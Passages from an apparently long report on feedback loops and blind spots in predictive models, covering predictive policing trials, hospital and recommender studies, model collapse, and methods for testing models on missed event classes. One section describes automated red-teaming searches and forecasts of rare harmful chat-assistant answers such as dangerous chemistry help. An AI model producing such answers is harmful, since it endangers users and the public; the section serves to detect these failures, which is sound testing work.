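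The 20% is an assumption. A simplified case shows how a small, stable error in a forecast can cause a very large error in how people act on it. Suppose two areas each record ten crimes a day without patrols, and police patrol only the area with the higher forecast. After one patrol, the patrolled area has 12 recorded crimes and the other has 10, so the patrolled area also gets every later patrol. A forecast based on simple counts would overstate that area's crime by only 20%, yet the area would get all the patrols.

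One objection to the study is that the survey locates drug users at home, while police may find them elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds, correctly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, though the comparison between arrests and actual drug use does.

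Critics also questioned whether drug crime was a fair test of PredPol's algorithm. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), cites emails in which a lobbyist for the company listed drug crime among the things it could predict. However, The Markup (2021) points out that the drug-crime study contains no forecasts that PredPol made for a police force. It also reports that independent reviews of such software are rare because the companies have not released their raw data.

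#### A comparison with older methods in Baltimore

The Oakland study doesn't show whether police would do better without the algorithm. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compares PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a high density of past crimes. The simulation covered 300 days and ran 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings differed in the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all or only aggravated assaults), and whether residents reported any crimes.

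Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime. One officer therefore detected half of the crimes there, two detected three-quarters, and a neighbourhood without officers had no detections. The records depended on the patrols much more than with the 20% in Oakland, so the effect sizes in the two simulations cannot be compared.

PredPol's method detected the largest average share of crimes over the 300 days in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. On the last day, however, a hot-spot method that used a year of data was the most accurate in six settings. A city that ran a short trial might therefore choose a different system from a city that waited a year.

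The paper concludes that predictive policing amplified bias faster than hot-spot policing, but its results are more mixed. A hot-spot method that used only one month of data had the fastest trend in the gap in police share in five of the eight settings.

In some settings, the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the Oakland study would suggest. The direction of the error evidently depends on the local records and on which crimes the model uses. The simulation also treats police records as the full list of crimes, so it can't measure bias from crimes the police never recorded.

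### Simulated doctors on real hospital records

Liley and colleagues simulated risk scores with invented patients, while *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) used records of about 130,000 real intensive care admissions at two American hospital systems. The researchers trained models on these records to predict death or acute kidney injury, then simulated doctors who acted on the predictions and prevented some of these outcomes.

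After one retraining on the altered records, the models' specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate, fell by between 9% and 39%. The range is wide because the drop depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well their treatment works. Both were assumptions in the study, and a real hospital rarely knows either in advance. The study is evidence that a single retraining can do substantial harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

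### Models trained on their own output

Researchers can run the feedback loop itself with generative models because it needs no people. They train a model, have it generate data, and train the next model on that data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using a small language model and Wikipedia text. Later generations predicted real text less well, and their output shifted towards text to which the first model would assign high probability. Rare content disappears first in this process. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

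Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually keep their old data. They trained successive language models on short children's stories and tested models that generate molecules and images. Errors grew when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed roughly stable when the output was added to it.

For linear regression, they proved that the error stays bounded. Suppose each generation introduces a squared error of e because its training data are finite. If each new dataset replaces the last, the total after n rounds is

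n × e

If the datasets accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data, and its squared error shrinks by a factor of i². The total is then at most

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times e. After ten rounds, the error is 10e with replacement and at most 1.55e with accumulation.

The two papers conflict less than the debate about them suggests, since they mostly make different assumptions about which data developers keep. Neither result offers much reassurance about class B. The proof requires random errors, but the false "harmless" labels in the bank's log all err in the same direction, so keeping the old logs only slowed the decline there. Research from 2025 and 2026 has shifted to how much fresh human data a loop needs but, as the previous section described, has not produced an agreed figure.

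### What people learn from a biased model

The simulations assume that people's judgement stays the same while the model changes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested that assumption in experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image model on the 5,000 answers and then showed its judgements to 50 new people. These participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the model's.

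| Who judged the faces | Sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% |
| Model trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the model | 49.9% |
| New group, while working with the model | 56.3% |
| New group, last block of trials | 61.4% |

The figures for the new group count only the answers its members gave before seeing the model's judgement of that set, so the members had picked up the model's bias and not just copied its answers. This result suggests that asking reviewers to decide before they see a score only partly keeps their judgement independent if they see the score afterwards.

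#### Why the model exaggerated the bias

The model's bias was about five times that of its training labels, and Glickman and Sharot traced this to noise. They trained the same kind of model on three other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels, with a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
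| The participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, slightly more often "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The model trained on random labels classified every set as sad, for the same reason that Taori and Hashimoto's hypothetical model always predicted "nurse". A slight bias in the labels is therefore most dangerous where labellers are also unreliable, as they are likely to be on an unfamiliar event class.

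#### Whether people do the same to each other

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the model. A second group studied the first group's answers, then judged new faces and called 54.8% of them more sad. This share was not significantly different from the first group's. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, showed no significant change.

In this comparison, the model was more biased than the people, and participants also knew it was a model. The researchers separated these two differences by mislabeling the source of the answers. In the last block, participants called 55.3% of the sets more sad when they believed the model's answers came from a person, and 54.6% when they believed people's answers came from an AI system. The model's stronger bias and the belief that answers came from an AI system both seem to have contributed.

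In a second experiment, the bias began in the algorithm. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, and one algorithm overstated it by about 25 points on average. The participants' own average error in that direction rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up with longer exposure, it averaged 5 points. An algorithm that was always right made people more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

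The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, which produced white men in 85% of its pictures of a "financial manager". After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to have that job. The choices of a control group who saw abstract patterns did not change.

These are controlled experiments, so they give good evidence that a biased model can make people more biased. They don't show a complete cycle, because nobody trained a second model on the new group's answers. The faces were also evenly split between sad and happy, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a model that almost never flags a rare class. If reviewers at the bank came to believe from low scores that class B payments are harmless, they would dismiss more than the half assumed in the running example.

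### The Los Angeles field trial

Police in Los Angeles tested PredPol's algorithm on real patrols between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the trial to look for racial bias. Brantingham co-founded PredPol.

Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Random assignment determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The analysis covers 510 days of patrols, counting each division separately.

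The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions didn't change significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them:

| Division | Chosen by | Arrests in boxes | Reported crimes in boxes | Arrests per crime |
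|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 33 | 221 | 14.9% |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 61 | 714 | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 34 | 485 | 7.0% |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 57 | 1,021 | 5.6% |
| Southwest | Analyst | 102 | 993 | 10.3% |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 208 | 1,937 | 10.7% |

The counts for the algorithm in North Hollywood are adjusted to the same number of days as the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that arrests rose because the algorithm found places with more crime. Arrests per crime, shown in the last column, support this because they stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

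The finding of no racial difference is weaker than it sounds because police made few arrests in the boxes. In Southwest, 71 of the 102 people arrested in the analyst's boxes were Black (70%), compared with 158 of 208 in the algorithm's (76%). A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from 4 points lower in the algorithm's boxes to 17 points higher, so the result is consistent with no effect or a fairly large one.

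Isaac reanalysed the box data and reported a statistically significant increase in arrests of Black residents. He converted the arrests to rates per 100,000 residents of each group, which doesn't change the ratio between the two kinds of day because the residents are the same on both. But he appears to have tested the rates as if they were numbers of people arrested, which would make a rise from 2 to 9 arrests in Foothill seem to be based on far more data than it was. The same kind of test on the actual counts gives a p-value of about 0.5.

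Two of Isaac's other criticisms are stronger. The first is that failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. The second is that Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for every kind of offence. Isaac found that 35–41% of arrests in these divisions during the trial were for "quality of life" offences such as loitering and drug possession. Officers have wide discretion over such arrests, so analysing them separately would have been a better test for bias.

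#### Why Oakland and Los Angeles don't settle the same question

The Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial used different kinds of crime data, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Oakland simulation used drug crimes, which mostly enter police records when officers discover them. The Los Angeles algorithm learned from burglaries and thefts, which victims usually report regardless of where police patrol. The urn model predicts a much weaker loop for crimes reported by victims. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police apply the method to arrests or discretionary crimes.

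The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, so if the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, an equally biased algorithm would have shown no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with.

The daily random draw also makes feedback harder to detect. It measures the immediate effect of a map well, but both kinds of day shared the same history. If patrols on Monday distorted the crime records, the distorted records were available on Tuesday whichever map the officers received. Any gradual build-up of distortion would have affected both groups of days and largely cancelled out of the comparison. To detect it, the police would have had to assign some areas to each method for the whole period and keep their data separate.

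The feedback may even have run in the other direction, since patrols that prevent crimes victims would have reported lower the next forecast for the same area. Crime fell by an estimated 7.4% at the average amount of patrol time in the algorithm's boxes, though the trial couldn't show that this was a bigger drop than the 3.5% under the analysts' maps. The Oakland simulation left out this effect because its patrols could only add crimes to the records. Which effect is larger probably depends on the type of crime, and neither study measured both.

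### Live tests of recommender systems

Recommender systems should be the best source of field data on feedback loops, because they learn from users' reactions to earlier recommendations and their operators can test changes on millions of people. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) searched for studies that tried to reduce bias in such loops and tested the remedy with a model that was updated during the test. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified, and 22 of those concerned recommender systems.

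Sorting the 24 studies by how they tested the remedy and what they measured gives the following picture:

| Type of test | Studies | Measured only performance | Measured fairness, alone or with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Live test with users | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Performance here usually means a measure such as the share of recommendations that users click on. This measure hides a neglected type of item or user for the same reason that overall accuracy hides class B. Seven of the ten studies with real users therefore measured nothing that would directly reveal a blind spot. Most of the evidence on fairness comes from simulated users, whose behaviour the researchers chose. In 17 of the 24 studies, at least one author worked in industry, which may explain the preference for commercial measures.

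The most relevant simulation in the review is by Akpinar and colleagues (2022), who studied recommendations of new contacts on a social network. Stoecker and colleagues cite it as evidence that a correction can work at first and then fail over many rounds of retraining. A developer who tested the correction only once would have approved it. Testing only once appears to be the usual practice, since the review cites a survey of popularity bias research in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without model updates.

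The design of a live test can also hide a feedback loop. In an A/B test, an operator shows one version of a system to some users and another to the rest. If both versions retrain on data from everyone, each learns partly from users' reactions to the other. Brennan and colleagues (2025), also among the 24, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. The Los Angeles trial had the same weakness because its two methods shared their history.

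The review selected studies of remedies, so it does not estimate how large these loops are in practice. It also notes that a loop that makes popular items more popular can be useful if they became popular because they are good. An operator can't tell from clicks alone whether an item became popular because of its quality or its earlier exposure.

### The missing field study

None of these studies followed errors on a rare event class, or people's overrides of a model, through several rounds of retraining in a working system. The closest studies each cover only part of this. The Allegheny County research described earlier observed real overrides, but not their effect on a retrained model. The Los Angeles trial ran for up to eight months in one division, but arrests never became training data for the algorithm. Live tests of recommender systems include retraining, but mostly measure clicks.

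Such a study would need a large audit sample in every round of retraining. Companies with this data may also be reluctant to publish a record of the frauds or illnesses they missed.

The evidence is stronger for the individual steps of the loop than for the loop as a whole, and it is not known how fast the steps compound in a real organisation. None of these studies provides figures from a real bank or hospital that could replace the invented retraining rule in the running example.

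## Testing a model for event classes it misses

Without field data on how fast blind spots grow, operators have to test their own models. Testing is fairly simple if they can name the event class and collect examples of it. Finding a class nobody has thought of is much harder, and most available methods need correct labels for events the model missed.

### Separate scores for named classes

To test a named class, a team collects confirmed cases, runs the model on them and counts the misses. A clean result proves less than it seems to. A model with a miss rate of p catches all of n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

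p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 30 cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. Getting that limit down to 1% takes 300 cases.

Estimating a miss rate to within a margin d takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For a miss rate of 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to 62. Class B's miss rate of 80% needs the same number, because p(1 − p) is the same. Halving the margin quadruples the sample to 246. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the bank would have to review about 62,000 randomly drawn events to find 62 from class B, which would cost $620,000.

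A team that only wants to know whether a blind spot exists needs far fewer cases. If the model missed 5% of class B cases, the same rate as for class A, the chance of three or more misses in ten cases would be about 1%. At a miss rate of 80%, three or more misses are almost certain. Ten well-chosen cases would therefore be enough to detect the problem in the running example.

The source of the ten cases matters more than their exact number. The current model will appear to catch every fraud that reviewers confirmed, because it flagged them for review, and to miss every unflagged fraud that victims reported. An audit sample avoids both errors, and cases from another bank may too, if the frauds there are similar.

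Test cases can also share an irrelevant feature. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing each separately tested subset with the whole dataset. The mix of diagnoses may reasonably differ between age groups, but the mix of slide scanners should not. If most slides from older patients came from one scanner, a low score for that group might reflect the scanner rather than the patients' age.

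Testing many classes creates false alarms. If a model misses 5% of every class and a team tests 50 classes with ten cases each, there is a 44% chance that at least one class will show three or more misses by luck. The team should retest any suspicious class on new cases before acting on the result.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* gives an example from hospitals, an audit of two models that select patients for conversations about their future care. The researchers calculated minimum sample sizes, asked clinicians for the correct labels, and combined these with the predictions and the patients' demographic data. In every setting, at least 76% of flagged patients were correctly flagged. Clinicians considered this the most important measure, but it doesn't count missed patients. Separate scores that did count them showed that one model tended to miss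 more of the Hispanic or Latino men whose race was listed as "Other".

### Constructed and simulated cases

When real cases are scarce, a team can write or simulate them. HateCheck, a published test set for hate speech detectors, contains 3,728 comments about seven groups. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, ran a public model on it. The model correctly classified 69% of all the comments, but only 47% of those about disabled people and 53% of those about trans people. The researchers didn't have to search for real examples, and they knew from the start which group each comment concerned.

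Constructed cases may not resemble real ones. Yang and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to sort texts by topic. Adding artificial examples to its instructions made the sorting slightly less accurate on average, and they suspect the examples were too unrealistic. A fraud analyst who invents class B payments may give them the features she associates with fraud. The model could then catch every invented payment and still miss the real ones. A simulator has the same limitation, because it can test only the situations its designers included.

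A safer approach is to change one detail of a real case and see whether the output changes. If a model misses a pair of glasses with clear frames, a developer can darken the frames in the photograph and run the model again. If the output changes, that suggests the clear frames caused the miss, but it doesn't show how often the model misses clear frames.

### Searching for classes nobody has named

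When a team has no particular event class in mind, it can use slice discovery, which searches a labelled dataset for groups of similar examples on which the model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known three-step method.

Domino first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. It uses models trained on pairs of images and text, so a photograph of a snowy road and the words "snowy road" get similar lists.

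Next, an algorithm groups the examples by their embeddings, their true labels and the model's predictions. For an example with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ, it calculates

Σⱼ P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where the sum runs over the candidate slices j. The algorithm adjusts the slices until they make the whole dataset as probable as possible. The parameter γ sets how much the errors count. At zero, the algorithm groups photographs only by what they look like. At a very high value, it sorts them mainly by type of error, and might put every missed bird into one slice regardless of what else was in the picture.

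In the last step, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and finds the phrase that best matches the difference. For a bird detector that raises false alarms on empty skies, a good description would be "sky".

#### How often the search succeeds

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting contained at least one slice on which the model was known to do badly, because the slice was rare, had wrong labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For 35% of the rare slices in the photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the correct name or a synonym.

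A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no blind spots, even though 36% was a clear improvement. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

Several earlier methods used the internal activations of the model under test as embeddings. In settings with trained models on photographs, those activations did nearly 15 points worse than embeddings from separate models. This is likely because a model that fails to distinguish a rare class may also represent it much like other classes. The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading cue, since its activations then contain information about that cue.

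A newer method by Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, links each example to its nearest neighbours and looks for a group of limited size with both high errors and many links inside it. On the same benchmark, they measured what share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice belonged to the known one:

| Method | Rare slices | Slices with a misleading cue | Slices with wrong labels |
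|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

Yu and colleagues also criticise the benchmark for counting only slices that someone had already labelled. A method gets no credit for finding a real weakness outside those labels.

In the running example, the labels are the main obstacle. The log records the 80 missed B events as harmless, so a slice discovery method would treat the model's "harmless" predictions for them as correct. With the right labels for all 2,000 harmful events, the bank could list the model's 175 misses, 80 of which are from class B. An investigator who read through them might notice the pattern without any special software.

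### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is a group of examples, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. The benchmark partly avoids this problem by comparing slices with known answers. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* reports a test in which 15 computer science students looked at slices from a model that detects objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in photographs. For each slice, they saw 20 images and described a group on which they thought the model did badly.

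The researchers then looked for new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
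| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. This result is more credible because it did not favor PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method. Even so, more than a quarter of the conclusions drawn from Domino's slices were wrong.

The wrong conclusions were hard to spot. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. A slice that seems to show a clear pattern is therefore no more likely than average to reveal a real weakness.

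This happens because the methods deliberately select errors. A slice can leave out the images the model got right, as in the earlier example of the zebra photographs, and those images would show that the model does no worse on the group as a whole.

The three participants who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two methods, and each gave a different one for 30%. The study involved few people and everyday photographs, so experts looking at fraud or X-rays may do better or worse. But its main lesson applies widely: a team should check a suspected weakness on new examples, including ones the model got right.

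### Checking a suspicion with semantic slicing

That check requires finding examples that fit a description, which is slow by hand and often impossible with a keyword search. For example, a search for "Muslim" or "Islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to find such examples. The user enters a description, and a language model decides whether each item in the dataset fits it. The user can then compute the tested model's accuracy on all the matching items, including those it got right.

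The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four sets of texts. Its most accurate automatic version had an average F1 score of 72%. F1 combines the share of group members that a method finds with the share of its selections that are right. Sorting 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 per group, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers. When the researchers examined 40 comments that SemSlicer had wrongly included according to the human labels, they judged that 24 did belong to the group.

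The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. It could do this despite imperfect sorting because a large gap in accuracy still shows when a group includes some events that don't belong. Suppose it recognised 90% of class B events but also included 1% of class A events. Among the 2,000 harmful events, it would select 90 from class B and 19 from class A. The model's miss rate on this mixture would be about 67%, which is lower than the true 80% but still easy to notice.

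At the same error rate, a search of all 100,000 events would return the 90 B events mixed in with about 1,000 others. SemSlicer also did worse on small groups, with an average F1 of 57% on a set of real comments in which each group made up less than 3% of the total.

Semantic slicing addresses the problem of misleading slices, but testers must already suspect that the model misses a particular class, and they need a language model that can recognise that class. A bank with a language model that reliably recognises class B payments should consider using it to screen them.

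### Learning from human corrections

Feedback from people who supervise a system can also show where it fails. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used such feedback to train a second model that predicts the system's blind spots, so that the system can ask for help in time. Ideally, the car that can't tell an ambulance from a large white car would learn to ask for help near any large white vehicle.

The difficulty is that feedback on such a situation is contradictory, because most large white vehicles aren't ambulances. Under the researchers' strict definition of a blind spot, one error is conclusive, while a correct action is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose 10% of situations are blind spots, and in each of these the system acts wrongly one time in ten. After k correct actions and no errors, the probability of a blind spot is

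0.1 × 0.9^k / (0.1 × 0.9^k + 0.9)

This is still 3.7% after ten correct actions. The researchers used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which alternates between estimating such error rates and estimating the true status of each situation until the two agree. They then trained a classifier to extend the results to situations nobody had observed. Because blind spots were rare, they gave the classifier extra copies of them and afterwards adjusted its cut-off to the true prevalence.

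The method was tested on two simple video games, with a program in place of the human supervisor. Feedback on randomly chosen situations worked best. In a game about catching fruit, when the supervisor accepted only the best action, a classifier trained on this feedback had an F1 score of 0.99 on new situations, compared with 0.46 for one trained on corrections made during play. A player meets some situations often and others never, so the blind spots found during play are not a representative sample.

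Corrections were still useful. In a game about flying a bird between pipes, with a supervisor who objected only to serious mistakes, the average reward was −316 without help and 13 with constant help. When the system requested help only in predicted blind spots, which was 14% of the time, the average was −125. When it learned from watching the supervisor play and then checking its own intended moves, it scored −373, worse than with no help. The supervisor had never got into trouble, so the system never learned about the dangerous situations its own play would lead to.

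The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the system can detect. If ambulances looked like every other vehicle, the car would have to request help all the time. The simulated supervisor also applied its rules without error, whereas reviewers in the running example dismiss half of the B events they see. A model trained on their decisions would learn to treat the dismissed events as safe.

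### Reports from users

People affected by a system may notice failures that no developer thought of. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) collected short written explanations of errors made by a model that detected whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. The model was over 99% accurate. Paid workers looked at photographs it got wrong and wrote 163 explanations, such as that the glasses had no rims.

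Ten AI practitioners then explored the reports with software that groups related words. Seven suspected a problem with thin, clear or missing rims, five with dark lenses, and four with covered eyes. This agreement suggests that the reports contained recognisable patterns, but it does not prove that the suspected problems are real. Reports describe only errors, so the model might handle most clear frames well. A worker may also guess the wrong cause, for instance by blaming clear frames when the real problem is that everyone with clear frames wore them low on the nose.

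To test whether the suspicions were useful, Cabrera and colleagues retrained the model with 673 extra photographs, many showing people with clear glasses or covered faces. At almost every training set size, this model did better than one retrained with 644 ordinary photographs. However, they measured performance on the general test set, not on the suspected groups, so the result is only indirect evidence that the blind spots were real.

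The experiment also didn't test whether users could discover failures themselves, because the researchers supplied photographs they already knew were wrong. In practice, users can report only what they can see and understand. The practitioners thought that reports would work well for detecting pedestrians or describing images and badly for financial data, where people often can't tell that something is wrong. A customer whose payment the bank wrongly blocks will complain at once, but a victim of class B may not notice the fraud for months.

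### Testing the dataset instead of the model

A team can look for likely blind spots before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes G-AUDIT, a method for generating hypotheses about sources of bias in a dataset. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the hospital where a scan was made, G-AUDIT estimates utility (how much the attribute reveals about the correct label) and detectability (how easily a model could infer the attribute from the input).

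An attribute with both high detectability and high utility is a possible shortcut, like the chest drain in the collapsed-lung example. A visible mark left by a scanner has high detectability but almost no utility if the scanner is used equally often on sick and healthy patients. A patient's postcode might be useful for predicting the disease but undetectable from the X-ray.

A team can also apply the method to test data. If the team found a link between chest drains and collapsed lungs in that data, it would know before testing the model to score untreated patients separately.

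Drenkow and colleagues' method can examine only recorded attributes. It identifies possible shortcuts, such as the drain, but the team has to test the model to find out whether it uses them. The method is also a poor fit for class B, whose main problems are scarcity and missing labels. Another dataset test, AEquity, is more relevant to scarcity. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, base it on learning curves, which show how a model's performance on a group changes as the number of training examples grows. A curve that is still rising suggests that more examples would help, while one that levels off at a poor score suggests a problem with the labels or the recorded facts. But the team can draw the curve only if it knows who belongs to the group.

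### Rare failures in language models

Users can ask a chat assistant almost anything, so developers can't list every kind of request in advance. They can automate part of the search for requests that lead to unwanted behaviour. One language model writes test requests, the assistant answers them, and a classifier scores each answer for some unwanted behaviour. The search then produces more requests like those whose answers scored highest.

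Such a search can try far more requests than human testers could, but nothing steers it towards kinds of harmful answer that the classifier doesn't recognise. A search rewarded only for success may also return hundreds of variations on one weakness and miss others. And because the search is designed to find failures, its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet them.

Random tests can miss rare failures. If 1,000 ordinary requests produce no dangerous answer, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% under the 3/n rule. At a million requests a day, that would be up to 3,000 dangerous answers.

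Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. An assistant may give different answers to the same request, so they estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it leads to the unwanted behaviour. Developers can compute the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear, so they can estimate elicitation probabilities far too small for a single trial to reveal.

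They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows. In their model, −ln(p_max) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests increases tenfold, where p_max is that highest probability. The following numbers are invented. The first two rows stand for measurements, and the rest follow from them:

| Requests | −ln(p_max) | Highest elicitation probability |
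|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast suggests that among a million requests, one will produce the dangerous answer about once in 160 attempts, a rate that a persistent user could exploit. The researchers forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

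The forecast holds only if the test requests resemble those that users will send. If users later send a new kind of request, or attackers design requests to break the model, the highest probability could be much greater than predicted. Developers also have to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can't discover unknown failures.

### Which method fits which problem

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it overlooks |
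|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | About ten confirmed cases, chosen without regard to the model's output | Large gaps on named classes | Classes without a name |
| Constructed cases | Someone who knows what the class looks like | Weaknesses for which real cases are scarce | Features that the invented cases lack |
| Slice discovery | Correct labels for missed events, and embeddings that separate the class | Groups of similar errors | Errors that the labels hide |
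| Semantic slicing | A suspicion and a language model that recognises the class | Whether the suspicion is right | Anything nobody suspects |
| Human corrections | Supervisors who notice errors | Situations similar to past errors | Situations that never came up |
| User reports | People who can tell that an output is wrong | Failures that developers didn't expect | Harm that people don't notice |
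| Dataset tests | Recorded attributes or groups | Possible shortcuts and shortages | Unrecorded features, and what the model actually does |
| Automated search | A classifier for the unwanted behaviour | Requests that cause it | Harm that the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Forecasts | Representative requests and a defined behaviour | The likely risk at a larger scale | New kinds of request |

The bank's choice depends mainly on whether it has heard of class B. If it has, ten cases from a suitable source will reveal the blind spot within a day. If it hasn't, slice discovery can't help until someone has correctly labelled some of the missed events, and customers may be slow to report them, so the bank would have to start with the audit of about 3,500 unflagged events described earlier. One confirmed event would be enough to suggest a name for the class, and investigators could then look for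 nine more.

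## Repairing the model, the review process and the loop

Once the bank has confirmed that its model misses class B, it can change the model, the way people review flags, or the way each month's events enter the next training set. Most repairs to the model assume that the B events in the training data are labelled correctly, but 90 of the 100 in the bank's log are labelled harmless. If the bank only gives the ten confirmed events more weight, the model still trains on the other 90 as harmless payments, so the bank has to correct the labels before it adjusts anything else.

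### Collecting more examples

Targeted collection adds real examples of the missed class, and it costs less when reviewers know where to look. Reviewers searching all unflagged payments would have to read about 1,190 to find one B event, at a cost of $11,900. If 60 of the 80 missed events went to newly opened accounts, as in the earlier audit example, finding one among payments to those accounts would take about 160 reviews and cost $1,600. A hundred more examples would then cost about $160,000 instead of $1.2 million.

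The easy-to-find examples all come from new accounts, though, and may teach the model little about the 20 missed events elsewhere. More examples also won't help if B events look identical to harmless ones in the bank's records.

### Resampling and what it does to probabilities

Developers who can't get new examples often rebalance the ones they have. Undersampling discards common cases until the classes are equal in size, and oversampling repeats rare cases. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example, usually by one over its class's share of the data, so a class B event would count 1,000 times.

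Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested resampling on records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They trained logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of facts about a patient into a probability, on the original data and on three rebalanced versions. All the models ranked patients by risk about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80.

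With a cut-off of 50%, the models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the cancers. Rebalancing raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data. False alarms rose by about the same amount either way.

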